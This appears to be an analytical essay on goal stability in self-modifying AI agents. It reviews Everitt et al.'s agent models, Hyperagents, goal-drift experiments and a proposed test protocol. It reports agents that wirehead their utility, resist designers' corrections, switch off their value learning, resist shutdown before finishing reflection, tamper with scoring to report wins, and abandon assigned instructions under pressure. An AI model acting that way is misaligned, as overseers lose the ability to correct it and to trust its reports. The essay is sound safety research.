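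An agent that deletes a goal to save memory still judges the change by its present goals, and concludes that the change serves them. The exceptions are therefore consistent with the argument, but they mean that an agent can judge changes by its present goals and still not keep all of them.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent, the Gödel machine, that applies this test to its entire program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the machine as able to rewrite any part of its source code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected future utility. This includes the code that searches for proofs, so a machine that starts with a slow search could prove that switching to a faster one would increase its expected utility, install it, and use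 it to look for further rewrites.

Such a machine can change nearly everything about itself, including how it reasons about changes, but it must justify each rewrite by its present utility function, even a rewrite of that function. In Koch's scheme, the machine can revise its rules and mechanisms freely, but it can change its evaluation criterion only if the new criterion is better by the standard of the old one. It also forgoes useful rewrites when it cannot prove they are useful, and Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about a successor that also relies on proofs.

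### Three ways to value a change of goals

Everitt and colleagues asked when the argument for goal preservation holds. In one version of their model, an agent takes an ordinary action at each step, such as a chess move, and also chooses the *policy* that will select its next action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of actions and observations. In the other version, the agent chooses its next utility function instead, and its next policy is whichever one is best by that function. The agent can leave itself unchanged by choosing the policy or utility function it already has.

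Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A policy can respond to the whole history, so a program that plays much better after a thousand games may have followed the same policy throughout. Similarly, a fixed law for values and standards can produce standards that keep changing.

The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.9, a future in which every step has utility 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

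What the agent does to itself depends on how it calculates the value Q of an option. Everitt and colleagues compare three calculations:

hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)]

realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

Here E is the average over what the agent may observe next, u is the utility of the present step, and V is the value of everything after that step if the policy in brackets chooses the actions. The hedonistic agent rates each step with the utility function it will have after that step. The other two use their present utility function throughout. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy π will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent knows that the policy it installs now will choose them.

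Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it enter a command in place of a move, and the command sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step on average by playing well, and would earn 0.1 by playing aimlessly once it no longer cared about chess. With γ = 0.9, the three calculations give these values:

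| Agent | Keeping the chess goal | Switching to a constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent switches. Theorem 14 of the paper proves this more generally. No step can have a utility above 1, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. An agent that sets its utility to a constant 1 gets that maximum. Afterwards it has no interest in winning. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its ratings, and it could be hard to stop. In milder cases, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

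The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself (Theorem 15). If two policies differ only in the change the agent makes to itself at one point, it calculates the same value for both, because neither its observations nor its utility function depends on the change, and it wrongly predicts the same later actions in both cases. It has no incentive to harm itself, but it might do so by accident, for example by damaging its own circuits.

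The realistic agent keeps the chess goal. Its 1.4 consists of 0.5 for the present step and 0.9 for all the aimless play that would follow. By Theorem 16, if the agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, every policy it later installs will also choose optimal actions by that function. The proof goes step by step, using contradiction. Suppose the present policy chooses optimally but installs a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, installing the original policy instead would have had a strictly higher value, so the present policy did not choose optimally.

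Bill Hibbard had already proved that an agent of this kind can be optimal without modifying itself. Theorem 16 is stronger because it covers every optimal agent, no matter how the agent chooses between equally good options. Such an agent may still rewrite itself to run faster, and it may install policies that would act badly in situations that never come up. It might also tamper with the chess program to make it report wins, since that would change the agent's observations but not its goals.

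This theorem covers none of Bostrom's exceptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that neither the agent's observations nor its utility depends on how it modifies itself. Under this assumption, no trading partner can reward the agent for changing its goals, the agent cannot care about its goals for their own sake, and deleting a goal frees no resources. The theorem supports goal preservation when a change of goals affects the world only through the agent's later actions.

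### What happens to the goals

As a rule for updating goals, the hedonistic calculation has a very strong attractor, a constant utility of 1. An agent that follows this rule would end up there whatever goal its programmers had given it, and it could get there in a single step. If they restored the chess goal, it would switch again as soon as it could.

The realistic calculation gives the rule next v = v, which has no attractor. The agent would always refuse to change its goal deliberately, but it keeps any accidental change, so these changes accumulate. If each round shifts the goal by 0.01 up or down at random, the typical distance from the original goal after 2,500 rounds is 0.01 × √2,500 = 0.5.

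An agent that foresees such accidents has a reason to prevent them. It could store three copies of its goal and compare them every night, correcting any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong on a given day, the chance that two or more go wrong on the same day is about 0.03 percent. The present goal is then an attractor, because the agent returns to it after small accidents by using an anchor that it doesn't want to revise. But the agent has to set up this check before the accident. If two copies go wrong in the same way, the check will change the third to match them.

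A small change of goal also causes little loss by the agent's present goal, so a small benefit can be enough for the agent to accept it. Suppose an agent gives a share x of its budget to animals in every round, and the rating of this under goal v is 1 − (x − v)². With v = 0.4, it gives 0.4, for a rating of 1. If its goal became 0.6, it would give 0.6 from the next round on, for a rating of 0.96 under its present goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, all later rounds together count as much as nine present ones, so the total loss is 9 × 0.04 = 0.36. If the goal changes by only 0.01, the loss is 0.0009, and the agent should accept the change if a partner offers something worth 0.001 in return.

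After fifty such bargains, the agent's goal would be 0.9. It would have lost 2.25 per future and gained 0.05 in payments, measured by its original goal. A realistic agent that foresaw this would refuse the first bargain, because it would expect to lose about 0.17 instead of 0.0009 if its successors accepted every later offer. But an agent that treats each offer as the last one can drift a long way, even though it judges every step by its present goal.

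Everitt and colleagues also point out that people may not want an agent to keep its first goal. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their corrections. It will also turn off its own value learning if learning works by replacing the utility function as evidence comes in, because an agent with a different goal will do worse by its current utility function. It may also stop exploring its environment if exploring lowers its expected utility.

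### Imperfect agents

The realistic agent of Theorem 16 always chooses the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model for agents that fall slightly short of this. It derives the worst possible loss for an agent that makes choices up to ε worse than the best one, has a slightly wrong utility function, has slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discounts the future at the wrong rate.

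Only imperfect choice can make the loss grow. After t steps, the value that such an agent fails to get from its remaining future can reach

ε/γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.01 at the first step, 0.026 at the tenth and 1.75 at the fiftieth. By step 67, it can reach 10, which is everything.

Discounting explains the growth. The agent might install a successor that plays perfectly for 66 steps and loses every game from then on. From today's point of view, that disaster costs 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may let it through. The more an agent discounts the future, the sooner this can happen:

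| Discount factor | Most it can lose | Step by which an error of 0.01 can cost all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 918 |

The agent that made the choice never loses more than 0.01 by its own calculation. The people who depend on the agent later bear the large loss, and Tětek and colleagues explicitly take these people's perspective.

Wrong knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect choice in this model. If the agent's utility function is off by at most ε = 0.01, the agent can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2, and the corresponding error in its beliefs can cause a loss of about 1.65, up to a constant factor. These losses may be larger at first than those from imperfect choice, but they don't grow however long the agent runs. An agent that optimizes perfectly will not install a successor that looks worse according to its slightly wrong knowledge, so it preserves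 the error without adding to it. If the agent also chooses imperfectly, the loss can again grow exponentially.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do this badly. They limit only the size of each error, and real errors might be mostly small or partly cancel out. They also assume that the agent can change anything about itself at any time and that no human corrects it. Still, the result means we can't conclude from Theorem 16 that an almost perfect agent would keep its goals almost perfectly.

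### Whether rationality forbids dropping a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object to an earlier step in the argument for goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The argument relies only on means-rationality, since Bostrom thinks almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. They argue that an agent that drops a goal does not violate means-rationality, because it took the means while it had the goal and no longer needs them after dropping it.

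They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals. They claim only that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows where critics disagree. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press the button. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and no longer has that goal on the second. One critic replied online that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing a necessary means to it.

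Southan and colleagues had anticipated this as the "delay objection". They answer that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure now that it will later lack a means necessary to its goal, but not when that means is having the goal itself. They reason that the failure can only happen after the agent has dropped the goal, and by then it isn't the agent's failure. The critic responds that irrationality consists in not taking the means, whether or not the agent ends up failing.

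The philosopher John Broome's version of the requirement supports the critic in Marian's case. As *An alternative norm of intention consistency* quotes it, someone who intends an end at time t, and believes that the end depends on a means she can bring about only by intending it, must intend that means at t. On the first day, Marian intends a blue wall and believes that it depends on pressing the button, but doesn't intend to press it. She therefore violates the requirement, even though she knows she will lose the goal the next day.

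She can satisfy a weaker requirement by giving up the goal immediately. On the wide-scope reading, which Way (2010) defends in *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason*, rationality requires her either to intend the means or not to intend the end. If she stops wanting a blue wall at the moment she decides against the button, she never intends the end without intending the means. So the timing objection is more plausible for an agent that drops a goal at once than for one that lets it lapse later.

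We can't predict what an agent will do from either reading. In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a commenter named Petr pressed this point with another example. On Monday, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal overnight and declines a slice on Tuesday. Petr counts this as a failure because he judges Tuesday by Monday's goal. Southan does not, because Ronya has already dropped the goal when she declines the cake, so she fails by "the goal" but never by "her goal".

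This resembles the difference between the realistic and the hedonistic calculation, and Petr suspected that the article was describing the hedonistic agents of Theorem 14. Southan denied this because dropping a goal only avoids dissatisfying anything and need not satisfy anything. But an agent that counted failures in his way would often prefer to drop its goals. If Ronya has a 10 percent chance of being too full for the cake, keeping the goal gives her an expected 0.1 failures and dropping it gives none. She would be indifferent only if she were certain to achieve the goal.

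Other commenters thought the objection worked only for extremely short-sighted agents. If two actions both yield 10 paperclips in the next step, but one also turns the agent into a cake lover, an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer either action. An agent that looks two steps ahead usually has a reason to prefer one. Southan replied that his claim was about what rationality requires, and that it didn't depend on how far ahead an agent looks.

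He thought the better challenge concerned what it means to have a goal. Seth Herd, another commenter, wrote that someone who tells his boss he has the goal of finishing a report, but has no desire to finish it, is more or less lying. If having a goal means having a mechanism that selects actions expected to achieve it, that mechanism will also select against dropping the goal. If it only means intending an end, the agent may have no such mechanism.

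One commenter argued, without relying on rationality alone, that people will probably build AI systems that judge the future by their present values. The commenter's reasons were that people are roughly like this themselves, current systems seem to be a bit like this, and nobody has a good plan for very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it is a narrower claim. It covers only the kinds of systems that people are likely to build, while Omohundro and Bostrom wanted their claims to cover any likely superintelligence, however alien.

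The narrower claim is also more useful for predicting whether values settle. If Southan and colleagues are right, rationality permits next v = v and many other update rules, so one has to know how the particular agent evaluates its future. Theorem 16 gives the update rule for agents that use the realistic calculation, and it holds whether or not other calculations would be irrational.

### Goals that refer to the outcome of reflection

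Bostrom remarks that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Someone can change her beliefs about her final goal without changing the goal. An agent could likewise be built to treat all its present values as estimates of what it would value after reflection, which is one way to have a final goal about one's own goals.

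Such an agent can behave exactly like one with a fixed goal but take the opposite attitude to reflection. In the earlier budget example, suppose reflection would lead the agent to a value of either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal probability. If its goal is fixed at 0.6, it gives 0.6 and expects reflection to make its later choices worse by 0.04 per round. With γ = 0.9, it would accept a one-time loss of up to 0.36 to avoid reflecting. If its goal is to give whatever share reflection would recommend, it also gives 0.6 for now, as a compromise between the two possibilities. But it expects to lose 0.04 per round until it knows the answer, so it would accept a one-time loss of up to 0.36 to reflect.

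Goal-content integrity still applies to the second agent. It will let its values change, but it will protect the process that is supposed to change them, since a different process might give a different answer. Its goal therefore has to specify that process, and many details matter.

Suppose the agent reflects by the linear model of mutual revision, with step sizes of 0.5 and 0.25. It starts with a value of 0 and a standard that recommends 1, so reflection would end at 0.67. Halfway through, an accident raises its value by 0.3. If its goal refers to the outcome of reflection from the original starting point, the right answer is still 0.67 and the agent should undo the accident. If its goal refers to the outcome from its current position, the right answer is now 0.77. The goal must also specify the order of revision, because the answer from the original starting point is 0.8 if the agent revises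 its value first and then its standard at each step, instead of both at once.

A goal defined by reflection from the agent's current starting point has a further weakness, because the agent can change that starting point. If giving animals nothing would be convenient, the agent can set both its value and its standard to 0, and reflection from there will lead to 0. The hedonistic agent makes the same mistake with its utility function. To avoid it, the agent has to judge changes to its starting point by the outcome of reflection from its previous starting point.

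The agent's incentives also depend on whether its goal refers to reflection it actually carries out or reflection it would carry out under certain conditions. In the first case, the agent has a reason to protect itself from interruption and manipulation, and to resist being switched off before it has finished. In the second case, it only needs to find out what the reflection would conclude, and could accept a good estimate from someone else.

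Some reflection processes never settle on final values. If a person alternates forever between weights of one third and two thirds, an agent that wants to do what she would want after reflection must be told whether to use her weights at a certain round, their average or something else. In the linear model with a steady bias, even averaging fails, because the values rise without limit and have no long-run average.

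The agent may come to think that its process has a flaw of this kind and want to correct it. If its goal specifies the process exactly as it was at the start, the agent will protect the flaw too. If the goal specifies the process as improved by reflection, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, the agent still needs an initial standard for what counts as an improvement. The part of the goal that the agent will not revise can be much smaller than a full list of values, but it still determines how the rest can change.

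Everitt and colleagues' model allows such agents. Its utility function rates whole histories, so a fixed function can rate an action highly if the evidence so far suggests that reflection would approve of it. Learning then changes the ratings without replacing the function, and a realistic agent has no reason to turn the learning off. Choosing a good function is a separate problem, which the model leaves to the designers.

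### Whether only the most central goal is stable

Most agents described in detail have several goals, some of which depend on others. In the discussion of the timing objection, one commenter suggested that Gandhi may oppose murder because of some deeper concern, which rests on a deeper one still, until the chain ends in something like the golden rule. On this view, only the goal at the end of the chain would be stable. Gandhi would revise his opposition to murder if the golden rule turned out to require it, but he would resist any change to the golden rule. Petr similarly compared an AI's goal to something as basic as a person's desire for consistent values. Southan replied that a person could decide that consistency doesn't matter in itself and give up even that desire without any failure of means-rationality.

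The view is clearly right about goals that an agent holds only because of other goals, since Bostrom's argument never covered those. It is less clearly right about an agent with several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related point about self-preservation. Surviving may help with one of an agent's goals but not with the whole set, so predicting whether the agent will try to survive requires assumptions about its goals and their weights. Similarly, an agent may find that dropping one of its goals is best for the whole set.

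Suppose an agent achieves 80 percent of what it wants for each of its goals, so its weighted total is 0.8. A trading partner dislikes one of these goals and offers to raise the others to 95 percent if the agent drops it. The agent would then achieve none of the dropped goal. If that goal has a tenth of the total weight, the agent's new total is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so it should accept. If the goal has half the weight, the new total is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so it should refuse.

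Since no goal can be more than fully achieved, no deal of this kind could persuade the agent to drop a goal with more than a fifth of the weight. An agent with four equally weighted goals would keep them all, although none of them is the most central. An agent with one dominant goal and several minor ones might give up some of the minor ones, and would approve of each deal by the goals it had at the time.

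## Testing AI systems that can edit themselves

An AI system may rewrite nearly all of its own program and still have no influence on the test that decides which rewrites are kept. So before asking whether such a system's values settle, we need to list what it can change and what stays fixed. It might be able to change its outputs, its memory, its prompts (the instructions it reads before each task), its code, the weights of its underlying model (the numbers that training adjusts), the procedure it uses to look for improvements, or the evaluation that determines what counts as an improvement. The evaluation corresponds to the standard in the earlier models. If it never changes, the system revises itself under a fixed standard.

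### An agent that rewrites its own improver

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can revise its own improvement procedure. Its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is a coding agent that edits its own code. A Gödel machine needs a proof before each rewrite, but the Darwin version makes the change and tests the result. Its ideas for changes come from a step written by people, which it cannot alter. This works for coding because an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at editing itself, whereas getting better at judging research papers does not improve an agent's ability to edit itself.

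A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts. The task agent solves tasks, and the meta agent edits the program, including itself. Both use a language model whose weights never change. The first version is deliberately simple. Its meta agent receives an instruction to modify any part of the code, along with earlier test results and the number of rounds left.

Each round has three steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
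2. The parent's meta agent produces a modified copy of the whole program.
3. The system tests the copy and adds it to the archive if it runs.

A version's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where m is the average of the three best scores so far and n is the number of working copies the version has already produced. If m is 0.6, a version that scores 0.6 and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. After four offspring its weight is 0.1, slightly less than the 0.12 of a version that scores only 0.4 and has none. The archive thus keeps weaker versions in play, in case something useful grows from them.

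The inventory for the main experiments looks like this:

| Component | Can the system change it? |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Yes, through its prompts and code |
| Memory and logs | Yes, and later versions built their own |
| Prompts | Yes |
| Code and tools | Yes, within a time limit per round |
| Weights of the underlying model | No |
| Improvement procedure (the meta agent) | Yes |
| Choice of parents | No, except in some preliminary runs |
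| Tasks, scoring and number of rounds | No |

### What the rewriting achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 rounds on two kinds of task at once. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible.

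The table shows median scores on the final tests over five runs, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any rewriting | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, with the first meta agent doing all the editing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
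| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The comparison with the first meta agent isolates the effect of an editable improver. The difference is statistically significant on both tasks, but the advantage over the hand-adapted predecessor is not. The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review also overstates how much judgment improved, because the first agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. One later version accepted 99 percent of papers and was right 49 percent of the time, so learning the format alone would account for much of the rise. On a coding benchmark, where the predecessor's fixed step fits the task, hyperagents rose from 0.084 to 0.267 and the predecessor from 0.142 to 0.307.

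A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the improver itself had improved. The team took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and used them to produce graders for solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agent stayed fixed for 50 rounds, so it could rely only on what it had already acquired. The median gain was 0.0 for the first agent and 0.630 for the transferred hyperagents. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The transferred programs contained general tools that earlier versions had written, such as a record of which changes had raised scores and a memory for conclusions.

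When everything in the program could keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Two quite different starting programs ended with nearly the same score, as one would expect if the score has a single endpoint, but programs with equal scores may work in different ways. Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds and suggest the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason.

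### A changing rule under an unchanging standard

These runs belong to Koch's structural regime because the system can revise its mechanism of change but not its criterion for a good review. The rule that turns one version into the next changes constantly, but the score always measures agreement with past conference decisions, and it determines which versions are likely to have descendants.

In one run, a system of this kind developed a criterion of its own without changing the standard. The meta agent recorded in its memory file that version 55 had judged 63 percent of papers correctly but was too harsh, accepting only 25 percent. Version 64 was right on 61 percent and accepted 53 percent, which the meta agent described as the best balance. After further changes, version 66 accepted 94 percent of papers and was right on only 52 percent. The meta agent diagnosed an over-correction and wrote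 stricter instructions.

The scoring doesn't measure balance, so the notes contain a criterion that no person supplied. But that criterion lasts only if versions built under it score well. If it kept lowering accuracy, versions that had dropped it would increasingly be chosen as parents.

Some preliminary runs made the choice of parents editable too. They began with random choice, and the newest version could rewrite the rule. The average score on papers and robots rose from 0.030 to 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 under the handwritten rule above. None of these differences is statistically significant. In all five runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with variants of a well-known formula:

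score + w × √(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1))

Here N is the number of offspring all versions have produced so far, n is the number this version has produced, and w sets how much the system favours versions it has rarely tried.

This comes closer to a revisable standard, because the choice of parents determines which changes are passed on. Still, the agents could change only how much the scores count, not what they measure. It would also be premature to call the formula an attractor. All five runs began with the same program, the same random rule and the same language model, so they cannot show whether other starting points would lead to the same formula. The language model had also probably encountered the formula in training.

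### Goals that slip during a long task

Hyperagents' scores measure skill. Other experiments measure something closer to values. In these, researchers write a goal into an agent's instructions and observe how long its behaviour continues to match that goal, although the agents have no standards to revise.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The agent's assigned goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and each stock served one goal at the expense of the other. The agent then received news articles and emails arguing for the opposite goal, though none ordered it to change. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that went into stocks serving the assigned goal, so a share of 80 percent without this pressure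 and 60 percent with it gave a score of 0.2.

After 30 steps, agents assigned to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those assigned to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case.

In another version, the agent first pursued profits for 2 to 64 steps as a means to its emissions goal, then had to switch back to pursuing that goal directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 such runs. But when it received emails and articles in favour of profits after 64 steps of profit-seeking, it mostly failed to sell the profitable stocks it already held, scoring 0.72 for this kind of drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, without outside pressure.

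To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores were much lower, so length alone does not explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text, drift increased with the number of such responses, so the agent may have been continuing whatever pattern was in its record. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. But when they erased the record and left the portfolio as it was, longer profit-seeking phases no longer produced more drift. The record of past actions is therefore part of the agent's state, and it can keep the agent near its earlier behaviour even though the written goal never changes.

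The score Arike and colleagues use counts only movement away from the assigned goal. If one run falls 0.1 below its baseline and another rises 0.1 above, the average drift is 0.05, not zero. They report that movement toward the goal was uncommon, so this probably made little difference, but a test for attractors has to record the direction of movement. The agents also had only ten steps to switch back, too few to distinguish a slow return from no return. All four models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using this test to compare newer ones.

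*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the direction of the pressure mattered. The agents carried out twelve programming requests under an instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, the instruction required an agent either to anonymise user records or to leave them intact for later analysis. In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued against the instruction. Each of three models ran each combination ten times.

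When the instruction favoured intact records and the comments favoured privacy, GPT-5 mini went from never violating the instruction to violating it almost every time, and Haiku 4.5 also drifted a good deal. When the two goals were swapped, both models almost always followed the instruction. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted mainly when the comments argued against privacy. When the instruction put speed before security, GPT-5 mini violated it in every run by the ninth request, while the other two models rarely did.

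Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents readily abandon instructions that oppose values they hold strongly. For GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5, these values resemble an anchor that training set and the instructions do not control. Grok's behaviour shows that the anchor differs between models. The experiment can't show whether an agent would return to its instructions once the pressure ended, because the comments kept coming. Violations could have increased because the arguments accumulated or because the record of past work grew.

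Some violations may have been failures to follow an instruction, and were probably not changes of goal. Two of the models increasingly ignored an instruction to write passwords into the code, even without comments arguing against it. A second language model that looked for deliberate violations did not confirm these.

### Restoring one part of an agent

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that restoring a changed component of an agent no longer undoes the change once it has spread to other components. He distinguishes five layers in a long-running agent: its original training, later training that shapes its behaviour, a written self-description, memory, and changes to its weights during use. He proposes a score for how hard each layer is to govern, which is higher if the layer changes quickly, affects behaviour strongly, and is hard to restore or inspect. The self-description scores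 0.02, memory 0.61 and changes to the weights 0.90, but he calculated these scores from illustrative values he chose, not from measurements.

Tallam also reports a small experiment with an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini, which began with a self-description that called it careful and aware of uncertainty. He replaced this with one that called it concise and decisive, and let the agent store memories of conversations with users who wanted quick answers. Then he restored the original description and kept the memories. Another model rated, from 1 to 7, how well the agent's answers to five workplace problems matched the decisive style.

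| Condition | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

After the restoration, 3.4 points of the 5-point shift in style remained, or 68 percent. The linear model of mutual revision can behave similarly. If an agent's value and standard have both risen by 0.3 and someone resets only the value, the agent settles 0.2 above its original position, keeping two thirds of the shift. The two figures are close by coincidence.

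The experiment has no comparison condition in which the agent keeps its careful description throughout, so it can't show what the new description contributed. One user asked the agent to remember that speed matters more than completeness. An agent with the careful description might have stored the same request and answered just as decisively. The 68 percent would then measure obedience to remembered requests, not a lasting effect of the edited description. The ratings also reached the top of the scale, which could hide a larger original shift. Because the experiment covered only one family of models and five problems, its result is mainly a reason to test memory separately.

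### Asking models to reconsider their preferences

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, came closer to testing reflection itself, using models that are now several generations old. They reasoned that long tasks require an agent to reconsider plans that aren't working. An agent that did this perfectly would reconsider any part of its plan whenever doing so would change its next priority. It would eventually examine and drop any high-level goal that could not survive such an examination.

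To measure stepping back, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that the models couldn't solve by factoring, and told them to try factoring first. They cut each solution into short pieces and asked at every cut whether the model should change its method. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend a change shortly before the point where it had actually made one. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. But different wordings of the question produced noticeably different answers, and the team had to choose a wording arbitrarily.

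The researchers also asked the models which of two cards they would rather have in the game Dominion, and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

Lucassen and colleagues see the readiness to remove cycles as a sign that more capable models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences. They acknowledge that the smaller number of cycles is hard to interpret, since it could also mean that GPT-4's preferences were already closer to stable. The test ended when the model said what it wanted to do, so it doesn't show whether the repaired preferences would have lasted through another round.

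The later stock-trading experiment is relevant to their worry about stepping back, because an agent must step back from a temporary goal to return to its assigned one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at returning, so it was also the most faithful to its assigned goal. Stepping back can therefore protect a high-level goal as well as expose it to revision, depending on whether the agent would still accept the goal after examining it.

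### A protocol for revisable standards

Testing whether an agent's values settle when its standards can change requires letting the agent revise both over many rounds. The protocol below is an original proposal, and its predictions come from the simple models in earlier sections.

The agent keeps one document stating its values, including how much weight it gives animal suffering, and another stating its standards, including how much it trusts principles. In each round, the agent reads some arguments and cases in random order and may revise the documents. The experimenter then erases everything else the agent has read or written. Otherwise, the agent might persist in its earlier behaviour merely by continuing a pattern, as the stock-trading agents seem to have done.

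After each round, the experimenter copies the agent, tests the copy and then discards it, so that the questions don't influence the original. The experimenter measures the value by giving the copy a fixed set of choices between helping people and helping animals. The copy's behaviour matters more than the wording of its document, because Tallam's agent no longer acted as its description said, even after that description was restored. To measure the standard, the experimenter gives a fresh copy of the underlying model only the standards document and asks what weight the document recommends.

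In one arm of the experiment, the agent can revise both documents, and in the other, the standards document is frozen. A control group reads the same material but can't revise anything, which shows how much the measurements vary without reflection. Each arm needs to test every combination of several starting values and several starting standards, and to repeat each test because language models answer partly at random. The starting points should be far apart. In the linear model with step sizes of 0.5 and 0.25, two agents with the same starting standard and starting values of 0.4 and 0.6 end only 0.07 apart, a difference that ordinary variation could hide. With starting values of 0 and 1, they would end 0.33 apart.

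Halfway through, the experimenter copies each agent's documents and raises the stated weight by 0.3 in one copy. Both copies then continue without further interference, unlike in the coding experiment, where the pressure never stopped. The experimenter should repeat this with a separate pair of copies, changing the standard instead of the weight.

The next table shows the earlier models' predictions for starting values of 0.4 and 0.6. In the frozen arm, the standard's recommended weight is always 1.

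| How the standard responds | Both documents revisable | Effect of raising the value by 0.3 | Standards frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls gently as the value rises (single attractor) | Both end at 0.67 | Disappears | Both end at 1 |
| Recommends 0 below ½ and 1 above (two attractors) | 0 and 1 | Disappears | Both end at 1 |
| Moves toward the value (a line of endpoints) | 0.80 and 0.87 | 0.1 remains | Both end at 1 |
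| The same, with a steady bias of 0.01 (drift) | Both keep rising by 0.0067 per round | 0.1 remains, and both copies keep rising | Both end at 1 |
| Recommends 1 below ½ and 0 from ½ up (cycle) | Both alternate between 0.33 and 0.67 | The alternation resumes, sometimes out of step | Both end at 1 |

The push distinguishes two ways the agent's endpoint can depend on its starting value. With two attractors, the effect of a small push disappears, but raising the value from 0 to 0.6 would send the agent to the other endpoint. On a line of endpoints, even the smallest push changes where the agent ends up. An agent that only protects its current goal would keep the full 0.3 push.

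It takes many rounds of measurement to tell drift from rest. If each measurement has an independent error of 0.05, the standard error of a slope fitted to n rounds is about 0.05 × √(12/n³). After ten rounds this is 0.0055, nearly as large as the drift of 0.0067 per round. After twenty rounds it is 0.0019, small enough to detect the drift. The slower drift of 0.0009 per round, from the example with a revisable anchor, would take about 70 rounds to reach three standard errors.

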